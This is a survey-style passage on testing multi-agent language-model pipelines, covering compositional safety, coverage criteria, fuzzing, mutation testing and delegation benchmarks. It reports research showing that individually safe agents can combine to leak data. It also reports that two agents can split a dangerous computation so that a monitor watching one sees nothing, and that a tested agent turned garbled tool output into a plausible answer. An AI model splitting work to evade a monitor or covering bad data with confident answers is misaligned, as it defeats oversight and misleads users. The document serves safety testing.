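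*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) compares a plain pipeline with one that uses a structured handoff protocol, on tests of reasoning and code generation. It argues for splitting work among agents on the grounds that the result is modular and easier to verify, not that it is more accurate than the best single model. Its tests are also a poor way to check whether agents pass on an unlisted condition during a handoff, because reasoning questions seldom include such a condition.

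Another way to make component tests more useful is to base them on the results of the whole system. *Optimas* (2025) describes a method that learns a score for each component, designed so that raising the score also improves the final result. Developers can then improve a component against its own score, with fewer runs of the full system. They still need some full runs because the scores have to match the final results.

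### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Agents that all keep their contracts can still do harm together. Spera proves this with an example of only three capabilities. If one agent can read customers' card numbers and another can send email outside the company, the two together can leak card numbers, though neither could alone.

In symbols, call the two capabilities *u*₁ and *u*₂ and the forbidden result *f*. There is one rule, which is that having both *u*₁ and *u*₂ makes *f* possible. For any set of capabilities *A*, the closure cl(*A*) contains *A* and everything that the rules make possible from it. A set is safe if its closure does not contain *f*. Then:

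$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

Each set is safe on its own, but their union is not. The proof depends on the rule requiring more than one capability together. If every rule needed only one capability, any route to *f* would start from a single capability, and checking the agent that had it would find the route.

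Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew this pattern, and presents its application to AI agents as the contribution. The theorem applies to checks of separate agents. Within the same framework, a team can instead pool the capabilities of the whole group and compute the closure, which takes little time even for a large system. Listing every capability and every rule is harder, and nobody can do it completely for a language model with general tools.

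Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a related result about messages. For each number *k*, they define a sender *α*ₖ that sends *k* and stops, and a receiver *β*ₖ that runs a dangerous program if it receives *k* and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, because the senders run nothing and a receiver alone gets no message. A sender and a receiver are unsafe together exactly when their numbers match.

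A list of approved agents therefore cannot allow every safe pair without also allowing an unsafe one. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four would have to be on the list. The list would then also allow sender 1 with receiver 1, which is an unsafe pair.

The proof rules out only an exact list. A team could keep all its pairs safe by banning every receiver of this kind, but it would also lose many harmless pairs. A component test could also expose such a receiver if the tester thought to send it the right number.

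Franco and Gershenson add that two agents can split a dangerous computation so that neither part is equivalent to the whole. A monitor with access to only one agent then detects nothing to block. Giving it access to every agent's context allows it to combine the parts, but it must still identify the result as dangerous.

These proofs show that unsafe combinations exist, but not how common they are in real groups. Spera also examined recorded sequences of tool calls from two public benchmarks and found "and" dependencies in 42.6% of them. Most such dependencies are harmless, so this figure is not a failure rate. In the paper's travel example, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check, and there is no reason to forbid the booking.

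### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports failure counts from an experiment on a single agent whose memory, prompts, skills and tools change as it gains experience. The experiment therefore tests how components combine inside one harness. The paper illustrates the danger with two updates. One adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and the other gives that group access to another bank account. Bob can use that account only after both updates.

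The researchers produced updates with published methods for self-improving agents and did not design any of them as attacks. For each pair of updates to different components, they ran the same request in four configurations:

- the original harness, with neither update
- the first update alone
- the second update alone
- both updates together

A pair of updates was eligible only if the agent was safe with the original harness, and stayed safe and still did the requested job with each update alone. The researchers counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule only when both updates were present, and they inspected the tool calls and other run records to confirm that the combination was responsible. They then repeated the test with sets of three updates, which were eligible only if every smaller combination had passed.

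| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe only together | Eligible sets of three | Unsafe only as a set of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | too few to analyse | |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Testing components two at a time would have missed the failures among sets of three, since every pair in those sets had passed.

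The percentages are much less informative than the existence of the failures. All the AgentDojo runs used variants of one refund-calculation request, and every pair included the same new tool, so the 22 failures are not independent. On Agent Security Bench, the new tool usually let the agent do something consequential, such as shut down a system, which may make failures more likely than an everyday update would. Each configuration was also counted as simply safe or unsafe, so chance variation may explain some of the differences. Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems. They used only one model, Qwen3-32B, and had no handoffs between agents.

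Tests of single updates were still useful. On AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 pairs were ineligible because the original harness or one of the updates failed on its own. The researchers also tried an existing method that re-evaluates the whole harness after each update, but it missed 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures. Such a method can check only the combinations that its test runs happen to activate.

### Groups compared with their best member

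Ability is as hard to predict from the parts as safety is. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four models in a free discussion. Each model first gave its own answer. The group then talked for four rounds, and the final answer was the majority's choice. The tests were 100-question samples from five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and the models came from a pool that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers measured the shortfall as a share of the best member's score:

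$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{best member's score} - \text{group's score}}{\text{best member's score}}$$

The gap between a group and its best member ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%. If the best member could answer 80 of 100 questions, a group with the smallest gap would answer about 75, and one with the largest would answer about 47.

Groups fell short even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. Members tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views, and groups that compromised more did worse, as did larger groups. Compromising also helped protect groups from sabotage, so their performance barely suffered when the researchers instructed one member to undermine the work.

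A group can also do far better than its members. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%, even though the subagents used a weaker model. The team did better partly because it did more work. Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while its single agents use about four times as many. The agents also divided up the searches, whereas the members of each discussion group all worked on the same question. In both cases, members' individual scores did not predict the group's result, because it depended so much on how they worked together.

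### Changing the model in one role

Several experiments change the model in one role, leave the other roles alone and measure the whole group, which comes closer to what a team does when it upgrades an agent.

How much a weak agent harms the group depends heavily on its role. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a software team with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. All five ran on Qwen Plus, and the researchers switched one agent at a time to the weaker Qwen1.5 32b. A weak engineer made the project fail. A weak tester lowered the completion rate but made the team look more efficient, because it found fewer defects for the engineer to fix. Anyone tracking only cost and speed would have counted that as an improvement.

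When several members were weak, multiplying their separate effects predicted the team's performance well. This resembles the multiplication in the refund example, but Xu and colleagues measured each effect inside the full team rather than in a component test. They also ran each configuration only ten times, with models that are now old.

The benefit of a stronger model also depends on which agent gets it. Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, tested teams of small Qwen models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches. Teams scored 48.3 when only the web-search agent had a stronger model, and at most 28.3 when only one of the other agents did. Once the web-search agent had the stronger model, further upgrades raised the score only to about 52.

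Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, worked with larger models. In their teams, one agent plans the task and another carries out the plan. They tried all 16 ways of assigning GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1 to the two roles, on five benchmarks. To separate the effect of a pairing from its price, they compared each mixed team with a same-cost blend of two single-model teams:

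$$\Delta(p,q) = \mathrm{acc}(p,q) - \big[(1-w)\,\mathrm{acc}(p,p) + w\,\mathrm{acc}(q,q)\big]$$

In this formula, acc(*p*,*q*) is the accuracy when model *p* plans and model *q* executes. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, makes the blend's cost match the mixed team's as closely as possible.

The largest differences were on a software-repair benchmark. With GPT-5.4 planning and MiniMax-M2.7 executing, the team scored 44 points above the blend. With the roles swapped, the team scored 8.1 points below it. Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 did worst, at 36 points below. The paper's introduction gives that last figure as the result of swapping roles in the best pairing, but the detailed results show it belongs to the Claude and GLM pair. On questions about company finances, where all four models performed similarly, the pairing hardly mattered.

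On four of the five benchmarks, the best model for a role was not the best model for the task as a whole. A team that chose its planner by overall scores would therefore often choose the wrong one. Because the comparison is with a blend, a negative number means that the team could have spent the same money better, not necessarily that a particular upgrade lowered accuracy.

Agents that communicate without text are even more sensitive to a swap. *LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of very small models in which the sender passes its internal numerical states to the receiver through a trained interface. In one pair, the receiver solved 12% of mathematics problems with the sender's help and 0.5% without it. With a different sender but the same interface, it solved 0.67%. Swaps are much less disruptive when agents communicate in text, since any language model can read it,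 but the experiment shows that an interface can depend on one particular sender.

Most of these studies show that the benefit of a better model depends on its role, and that some upgrades waste money. Few show the exact pattern in the refund example, where an agent improves on its own test but makes the whole group worse. Theory allows for this pattern. Xie and colleagues prove lower bounds for a team's performance as its agents train, but they exclude the moment when someone replaces an agent, because the replacement itself may make the team worse.

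Developers can run this kind of comparison on their own systems. *IF-MAP* (2026) describes a method that ranks the agents in a workflow, gives a stronger model to a top-ranked one, and tests the workflow with everything else fixed. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* reports that comparing versions of a system that differed in one component shortened an engineering team's average cycle for improving a model from two or three weeks to two or three days.

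### Separating a decision from what follows it

Once a team knows that a replacement has made the group worse, it needs to know why. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) reviews studies that replace one decision-making component of an agent, such as the one that selects tools or the monitor that warns of errors. It splits the effect of a replacement into the *rule*, which is how the component decides, and the *response*, which is what its decision leads to, including the information it supplies to the rest of the system.

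Let *μ*(*d*,*r*) be the average result with rule *d* and response *r*, and let 0 mark the old version and 1 the new one. The total effect is then:

$$\mu(d_1,r_1)-\mu(d_0,r_0) = \underbrace{\mu(d_1,r_1)-\mu(d_0,r_1)}_{\text{effect of the rule}} + \underbrace{\mu(d_0,r_1)-\mu(d_0,r_0)}_{\text{effect of the response}}$$

In the refund service, the rule is how the policy agent decides cases, and the response is how its summaries affect the payments agent. The earlier figures give a success rate for each combination:

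| | Old style of summary | New style of summary |
|---|---|---|
| Old decisions | 85.7% | 76.7% |
| New decisions | 87.5% | 78.3% |

The better decisions add 1.6 points and the new summaries subtract 9.0, for a net loss of 7.4. The team should keep the new decisions and go back to the old style of summary, perhaps with a fixed template. Without separating the two effects, the team might have rejected the new policy agent altogether.

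The size of each piece depends on the order of the calculation. If the team changes the decisions first, the decisions add 1.8 points and the summaries subtract 9.2. The order makes little difference here, but it can make a large one when the rule and the response interact strongly. The split also cannot separate their effects when the old rule never acts. For example, if the old system had no monitor, a new kind of warning message could not change the result under the old rule, so the formula would assign the entire effect to the new monitor's judgement.

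In a study of monitors that Zhang and Chang discuss, adding a monitor and information on how to recover from a fault raised the share of completed workflows from 10.9% to 28.1%. This gain does not establish that the monitor was good at spotting faults. When the researchers moved the same number of warnings to other points in the run, they found no clear difference: the original timing was better by 0.88 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.39 to 6.14. The recovery information did make a measurable difference.

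The review also contains real cases in which a component's score improved while the final result got worse. At one setting, a tool called SchemaRouter chose data fields more accurately (0.75 against 0.59), but the accuracy of the final answers fell from 0.71 to 0.56. Another method made an agent more likely to pick the right tool when that tool was on its shortlist (93.1% against 87.1%). Overall accuracy still fell from 73.3% to 71.7%, because the shortlists included the right tool on different sets of questions.

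Few studies make the comparisons needed to explain such results. Zhang and Chang examined 94 comparisons and diagnostic results in detail, and only 33 measured complete tasks with the replacement in place. Nine of those 33 documented that the response stayed the same, and only three of the nine also reported the uncertainty of the difference. The reviewers selected these cases to suit their purpose, so the counts do not describe the whole field. The cases also involve components of agents more often than whole agents, so there is even less evidence about what happens when a team replaces one agent in a delegation chain.

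## Coverage: how much of a delegation structure a test suite exercises

Every chain test requires several model calls, and no team can try every request on every chain. A team can use coverage to see what its tests leave out, but it first has to decide what to count.

Testers of ordinary software have long measured coverage by counting the lines of code that a suite runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that agents have no widely accepted standard for coverage, and that developers rely on their own judgement instead, for example by covering the edge cases they know about or grouping similar user queries.

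### Five things to count

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) counts the agents, permitted tools, forbidden tools and handoffs in a group's declared structure, but not complete paths through the group.

The main example is an airline help desk, one of OpenAI's sample programs. A triage agent receives the customer's message and has no tools. It can hand the conversation to an FAQ agent, which may look up answers with one tool, or to a seat-booking agent, which may change seats with another. Each specialist can hand the conversation back to the triage agent. No agent may use another agent's tool, so there are four forbidden pairs of agent and tool.

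A suite can have full coverage of one kind and still miss something of the next:

| What the suite counts | Number in the help desk | How a suite can cover all of these and miss something in the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3 | The FAQ agent answers from memory, so its lookup tool never runs |
| Permitted tools | 2 | No message tempts an agent to use another agent's tool |
| Forbidden tools | 4 | Every conversation ends with a specialist, so neither specialist hands it back |
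| Handoffs | 4 | No customer asks a question and then changes seats in the same conversation |
| Complete paths | No limit | |

The number of paths has no limit because a customer can keep going back and forth between the triage agent and the specialists. A team has to cap conversation length before it can count the paths.

Full coverage in a lower row doesn't guarantee full coverage in a higher one either. For example, conversations can pass through all four handoffs without any agent using a tool. Reporting a separate figure for each row therefore seems best. *AgentAssay*, however, combines five coverage measures of its own into a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero.

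Forbidden tools are hard to count toward coverage because an agent that behaves correctly never calls them. If the absence of a call counted as evidence, a suite of only baggage questions would cover the rule that the FAQ agent must not change seats. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's definition therefore requires a trace that shows the restriction taking effect, such as a refusal or a blocked call.

Even then, the agent may have another way to do the same thing. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found overlapping routes to similar powers in 152 of them. An agent barred from using a file-editing tool might still edit the file from the command line, and a test of that restriction would not reveal this.

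### How quickly paths multiply

Suppose a workflow has four stages, and any of three agents can do the work at each stage. There are 3 × 3 = 9 possible handoffs between each stage and the next, or 27 in all, and 3⁴ = 81 complete paths.

| Goal | Number to cover | Paths needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent | 12 | 3 |
| Every handoff | 27 | 9 |
| Every run of three successive agents | 54 | 27 |
| Every complete path | 81 | 81 |

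Each path exercises three handoffs, so covering all 27 takes at least nine paths. Nine are enough. If the agents at each stage are numbered 1 to 3, each path can use one of the nine combinations of agents at stages one and two, then repeat the same two numbers at stages three and four. This gives 1-1-1-1, 1-2-1-2, 1-3-1-3, 2-1-2-1 and so on, and every possible handoff appears in one of these paths.

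The same method works for runs of three agents. There are 27 that start at stage one and 27 that start at stage two, and each path contains one of each, so the team needs at least 27 paths. Using every combination of the first three agents, and giving the fourth agent the same number as the first, covers all 54 runs in 27 paths. Each test exercises only one complete path, so covering every complete path takes as many tests as there are paths.

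Full handoff coverage can leave a larger share of paths untested as chains get longer. A chain with ten stages and three options at each has 59,049 paths, but nine of them can exercise every handoff. A suite could therefore report 100% handoff coverage after testing about one path in 6,500.

The choice of paths matters as well as the number. In the nine paths above, the agents at stages one and three always have the same number, so agent 1 at stage one never works in the same run as agent 2 at stage three. If agent 1 uses an odd phrase that the next agent copies faithfully and agent 2 at stage three misreads, the suite can't find the problem. A better set of nine runs every agent with every agent from every other stage: 1-1-1-1, 1-2-2-3, 1-3-3-2, 2-1-2-2, 2-2-3-1, 2-3-1-3, 3-1-3-3, 3-2-1-2 and 3-3-2-1.

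Testers of ordinary software call this *combinatorial interaction testing*. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) illustrate it with a program that runs on two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. The program has eight possible configurations, but testing four is enough to cover every pair of settings. They also counted how many values it took to trigger known failures. In a web server, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of failures, and two values together caused another 30%. Three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%.

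According to the US standards agency NIST, most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. It also cites several studies in which testing all combinations of four to six factors caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught.

The rule comes from software whose settings take a few fixed values, so it may not hold for agents, which pass each other free text. If a combination of agents fails on only one run in ten, a single test of it will also probably miss the failure. When Zhang and colleagues combined harness updates, they found agent failures that needed three components. The better set of nine paths includes only nine of the 27 ways to combine agents from any three stages, so it would miss two-thirds of the failures that depend on three particular agents.

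### From a workflow's code to a list of tests

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's method turns the declared structure of a workflow into tests in four steps:

1. **Extract the graph.** A program loads the workflow's code and reads off the agents, tools, permissions, restrictions and handoffs. It drops any agent that no series of handoffs can reach from the entry agent.
2. **List the obligations.** An *obligation* is one thing that at least one test must exercise. The help desk has 3 agents, 2 permitted tools, 4 forbidden tools and 4 handoffs, so it has 13 obligations.
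3. **Generate requests.** A language model writes a customer message for each obligation. The message may not name the agent or tool it is aimed at, since a real customer wouldn't know the name.
4. **Check the traces.** The software runs the message through the workflow and looks in the trace for the expected handoff or tool call. If it isn't there, the model sees what happened and tries again, up to five times in all.

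For a suite *X* and a list of obligations *O*, coverage is then:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,O)=\frac{\left|\{\omega\in O:\text{ some test in }X\text{ exercises }\omega\}\right|}{|O|}$$

The language model only proposes messages. A fixed rule determines from the trace whether a message worked, so a request that merely looks plausible doesn't count as a success.

Triggering a handoff often takes more than one attempt. In another of OpenAI's samples, a general assistant should hand Spanish speakers to a Spanish-speaking assistant. The model's first message asked in Spanish for help with a translation, and the general assistant answered in Spanish itself. The next two messages also failed to trigger a handoff. The fourth asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, and the general assistant then handed over the conversation.

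A test that needs this much coaxing shows that the handoff works, but it may not resemble anything a customer would write.

### What the generated requests reached

Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried the method on ten workflows, all based on OpenAI's software kit and most the size of a demonstration or research project. Together they had 49 agents and 403 obligations. GPT-4.1 mini generated the requests and powered the agents.

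| Obligation | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools used | 45 of 65 | 69.2% |
| Handoffs made | 31 of 41 | 75.6% |
| Forbidden calls elicited | 23 of 248 | 9.3% |

The figures in the paper's abstract are 54 of 75 for permitted tools and 36 of 48 for handoffs. The figures above are probably the right ones because they match the paper's count of obligations, though the percentages differ little.

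The requests were least likely to reach targets two or more handoffs from the entry agent. In the four workflows where every tool was at most one handoff away, they reached all seven permitted tools. In three larger workflows with a coordinator and several specialists, they reached 19 of 23. In the remaining three, they reached 19 of 35.

Tools further down the chain are harder to reach because each test starts with one message to the entry agent. To reach a tool two handoffs away, two agents in turn must pass the task to the right specialist. Either may instead answer the customer itself or choose another specialist whose role sounds similar. If each agent made the intended choice 80% of the time, a message would get through both handoffs only 64% of the time. The model that writes the test messages also isn't given the route to the tool, which Kahani and Bagherzadeh suggest supplying in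 future work.

Distance doesn't explain all the misses, though. One workflow, an investment adviser, accounts for 11 of the 20 missed tools. Many of these were handoffs that the extraction step had wrongly listed as tools. The test software couldn't call them as tools, so the misses in this workflow are partly a measurement error.

A higher count is worse for forbidden tools, because the study counted a restriction only when a request led an agent to attempt the forbidden call. In one case, a request for recent viral posts led a social-media agent to try a web search outside its permissions. The other 225 restrictions may have held, or the requests may never have tested them. This count is much narrower than the paper's definition of coverage, under which a refusal would also count.

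It also misses some violations. None of the four requests aimed at the help desk's restrictions got the intended agent to break its rule. But the request meant to tempt the seat-booking agent into using the FAQ lookup tool led the triage agent, which isn't allowed to use that tool either, to try to use it. The study scored each request only against its intended target, so the help desk's official result is 0 of 4.

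Testing restrictions also takes much of the evaluation time. A workflow for venture investors had 12 agents and 12 tools, and 132 of the 144 agent-tool pairs were forbidden. Testing this workflow took nearly half of the whole evaluation's eleven hours. The number of handoffs to test often grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, but the number of forbidden pairs can grow with the number of agents multiplied by the number of tools.

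Each result comes from a single run, with stubs in place of the real tools. A second run might reach a somewhat different set of obligations. None of the four criteria counts complete paths, so even covering all 41 handoffs would not show whether the agents work well in every order the workflow allows.

### Searching for untried behaviour

Another way to build a suite is coverage-guided *fuzzing*, which repeatedly varies the tests and favours variations that reach something earlier tests did not. FLARE, the tool that found the stuck video-making program, applies it to agent groups built with AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents.

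FLARE first has a language model read the program's source code. The model writes a specification of what each agent should do, then lists the behaviours to look for and every legal order in which the agents can act. The video-making program has one legal order if its agents speak in a fixed sequence and two if they converse freely, because the voice actor and the graphic designer can work in either order once the script is ready.

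Each test case combines a task, the settings of the agents' models and a starting order for the agents. FLARE picks a case and changes one agent's model settings, for example by making its output more random or switching to a different model family. In free conversations, it may also change the starting order. It does not change the task's wording, because a new task might need a new specification. After the run, a language model matches the log to the listed behaviours and paths. If coverage rises, FLARE becomes more likely to pick that case and that kind of change again.

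When time runs out, one agent compares the logs with the specification and reports failures, and another reviews the reports.

Hui and colleagues ran FLARE on 16 open-source programs of 80 to 550 lines. It covered 96.9% of the legal paths on average and found 56 previously unknown failures, plus five crashes. Of these failures, 25 concerned an agent's own task, such as an agent that analysed property in Milan after being told to look at Rome. Another 16 concerned tools, 11 the end of the session and 4 the order of speakers. Under FLARE's classification, only the last two groups, 15 failures in total, arose from how the agents interacted. FLARE changes model settings to provoke new behaviour, so some failures may depend on settings that the developers never used.

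FLARE's 96.9% coverage of complete paths is not comparable with the 75.6% coverage of handoffs in Kahani and Bagherzadeh's study. FLARE's figure is much higher even though complete paths are normally harder to cover, but the two studies measure coverage differently. Kahani and Bagherzadeh take their total from the handoffs in the code, while in FLARE language models determine both the total and what each run has covered. Most of the programs in FLARE also have few legal paths, and the 96.9% is an average of 15 programs at 100% and one at 50%.

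The choice of language model changes the result. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro inside FLARE and tested the same programs, path coverage fell to 90.6%, while the number of non-crash failures rose from 56 to 67. A team could still use path coverage to compare two test suites for one program if it kept the list of paths and the model fixed.

### How much real projects test

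Developers' own test suites show current practice better than experimental tools do. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured the existing tests of ten popular agent systems, including OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with about 850,000 lines of code. They looked in particular at harness code that depends on a model's output, such as code that parses a reply or carries out a tool call the model requested.

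On average, the tests ran 44.27% of the lines in the harness code that depends on model output. Coverage ranged from 5.39% for RD-Agent, a research system, to 92.83% for Kimi Code, a coding agent. That part of the harness makes up 22% of the programs' lines and 32% of their branches, the points where the code chooses between alternatives.

Xiong and colleagues then took a random sample of 700 *predicates*, the conditions that decide which branch the code takes. A predicate is fully covered if the tests produce every outcome. For example, a predicate that checks whether an agent has finished needs one test in which the agent has finished and one in which it hasn't.

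| Purpose of the predicate | In the sample | Fully covered | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling tool calls | 165 | 63 (38.2%) | 64 (38.8%) |
| Orchestration | 98 | 14 (14.3%) | 62 (63.3%) |
| All purposes | 700 | 179 (25.6%) | 349 (49.9%) |

Orchestration had the lowest share of fully covered predicates. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this is because its tests are harder to set up. A tool call has a fixed format, so a developer can easily write a valid one and vary it, but an orchestration decision may depend on everything the agents have done so far, which the test has to reconstruct. Kimi Code's developers have made this easier with reusable scripted models, fake tools and local servers. OpenClaw's tests, which cover 56.73% of the lines, also use many stand-ins, but in a less organised way.

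Half of the ten systems have only one agent, so these predicates don't all concern handoffs. The tests also generally replace the model with prepared replies, so they can show that the harness sends a given reply to the right place, but not that a real model would produce such a reply. They therefore take little compute and complement chain tests. If no test reaches an orchestration predicate, that decision about what happens next hasn't been tested even with prepared replies.

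### Mutation testing

A test can run a faulty line of code and still pass. *Mutation testing* checks for this by planting faults in the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

Suppose the harness in the refund service rejects any refund greater than the price of the order. The team tests a refund of 20 on an order of 40, which should go through, and a refund of 50 on the same order, which should not. The tests exercise both outcomes of this condition, so its coverage is complete. A mutant then changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". Both tests still pass, even though the service would reject every full refund. The surviving mutant shows that the team needs a test with a refund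 of exactly 40.

In the ten systems Xiong and colleagues studied, the average mutation score for harness code that depends on model output was 33.60%. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test reached. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran without failing. Better coverage alone wouldn't catch those, because the tests already reach the fault but don't check its effect. Even Kimi Code's suite, which ran almost 93% of the lines, killed only 71% of the mutants.

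In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted faults in the delegation structure itself by changing the same ten workflows in 14 ways. Some changes removed or redirected a handoff, while others altered who may use which tool, made a tool fail, or cleared an agent's instructions. They ran each of the 1,084 mutants three times per test and counted a mutant as killed if at least two of the three runs differed from the original's usual behaviour.

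They compared three simple suites, each meant to imitate a common style of testing. The columns show the share of mutants that each suite killed, by the kind of difference that counted:

| Suite | Different tools or handoffs | Different outcome or order of steps | A forbidden tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke tests of everything near the entry agent | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| One or two tests per agent, as in a task benchmark | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
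| A random tenth of the obligations | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |

The last column covers the 177 mutants in which an agent made a call that the original workflow forbids. The benchmark-style suite missed half of them, because ordinary customer requests rarely give an agent a reason to misuse a tool. Dai and colleagues found a similar gap in open-source projects, whose tests rarely target adversarial input or failures in multi-step tool use.

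For teams that often edit prompts, the most relevant mutants are those with an agent's instructions cleared. The three suites detected only 27% to 38% of these. They detected 19% to 28% of the mutants that removed a restriction on a tool, though in this experiment removing the restriction alone didn't make the tool available. When the change also gave the agent permission to use the tool, they detected 49% to 62%.

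A suite that tests every obligation scores 100% in this study only because the score excludes any mutant that no test in the full suite can detect. For differences in tools and handoffs, this removes 101 of the 1,084 mutants. Some of those 101 may have been harmless.

Chance may also have helped the larger suites, because ordinary variation between runs is more likely to be counted as a kill when there are more tests. Requiring a kill to appear in two runs out of three reduces this problem without removing it.

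Planted faults may not resemble real ones, so Xiong and colleagues also used real bugs. Their tool, HarnessTester, has a language model write tests for harness code that existing tests miss. It gives the model definitions from the program so the test data has the structure the code requires. On code that depends on model output, it raised line coverage by an average of 26 percentage points. It also fully covered 22 of the 62 orchestration predicates that the developers' tests had never reached.

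They then collected 250 past bugs that the projects' own tests had not caught. For each one, they gave HarnessTester a list of the functions or classes that contained the bug, but no description of what was wrong. HarnessTester exposed 43 of the bugs, compared with 2 for the best general-purpose tools. It still missed more than four out of five, even though it had been given their locations.

On recent versions of the same systems, HarnessTester found 122 bugs, 88 of them new. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Its harness removes passwords and other secrets before saving a session, but it missed those in a list within another list. A test that only ran the saving code would have passed, because finding the bug required planting a fake secret in such a list and searching the saved file for it.

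### What coverage leaves out

Coverage doesn't measure whether the behaviour was correct. If a customer asks the refund service to wait for a new bank card, and the service pays at once, the run still reaches all three agents, includes both handoffs and uses the payment tool. On every measure in the first table except forbidden tools, this faulty run could score as well as a correct one.

In their coverage study, Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the help desk's tools return garbled data and counted a test as passed if the agent called the tool, didn't crash, gave a substantial reply and didn't show the customer a raw error message. The agent passed every time, even though in some runs it had turned the garbled data into a plausible answer.

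Coverage also can't measure behaviour that nobody declared. In the same study, an agent-tool pair that the code neither permits nor forbids produces no obligation, so a suite can reach 100% coverage without testing it. When an orchestrator defines its own subagents, as Anthropic's does, there is no complete list of handoffs to extract. The graph also omits the text of the messages. If a new policy agent writes its decisions in a different style, the agents, tools and handoffs in the graph stay the same, so the old suite's coverage would be the same if the requests took the same routes.

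Testers can build a map from what the system does instead of from its declared structure. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for single agents that talk to customers. Its tool, AgentEval, holds conversations with an agent without seeing its code. A language model labels each reply with the step it represents, such as asking for confirmation, and the tool links steps that follow one another. For an airline agent, the map had 46 steps and 54 links.

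AgentEval then replays a conversation up to a chosen step and does something the agent might mishandle. For instance, it might say "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation, to see whether the agent cancels the booking anyway. Across four agents, its tests covered an average of 39 to 46 distinct checks and limits per agent. Tests that a language model wrote from the same conversations without the map covered up to 9.6 fewer.

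A map of this kind can include behaviour that the developers never wrote down, but only if one of the conversations triggered it. It also shows only what appears in the agent's replies. In the refund service, a customer would see the same confirmation whether the policy agent had checked the rules or skipped them, so a team would need to map its handoffs from the traces.

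## What multi-agent benchmarks test and where delegation fails

A team that writes its own chain tests has to invent the requests and work out what a correct result looks like. A public benchmark supplies both, along with scores for well-known models. Many agent benchmarks give a single agent every tool, so there are no handoffs to test, but four benchmarks from 2026 measure delegation or the coordination it depends on.

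### Finding the right colleague

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) describes EntCollabBench, a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent can open only its own department's systems and, in most cases, shared ones such as email and calendars. If a task needs another department, the agent has to message a colleague there with everything the colleague needs to know.

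In 200 of the 300 tasks, the agents change company records, for example by updating an incident and then publishing a help article about it. In the other 100, finance, legal and procurement agents approve or reject a request under written policies. Sixty of the 300 tasks run in several stages, each starting with a particular agent.

The software loads the same records into fresh databases before every task and checks afterwards how they have changed. Three language models then vote on whether each agent did its part, and a task passes only if every agent involved passes. The votes agreed with human judgement in 97 of 100 cases. All three judges were also among the 12 models tested, which could bias the votes.

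DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, completing 62.0% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 52.7%, GPT-5.4 completed 42.3%, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, completed 7.7%. These results date from May 2026, and several of the developers have released newer models since.

Individual agents did much better than whole chains. In the multi-stage tasks, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 79% of their individual parts. They completed only half of the record-changing tasks and a quarter of the approval tasks. Yu and colleagues also measured where the three-stage tasks broke down, averaged over models:

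| Tasks still fully correct after | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing records | 77.3% | 61.4% | 24.5% |
| Approvals | 61.4% | 30.1% | 22.3% |

Of the record-changing tasks that were correct after two stages, only 40% were still correct after the third, which often combined emails and meetings with a final handoff. Approvals failed mostly at the second stage, where the agents received a summary of earlier decisions but had to judge the new request independently.

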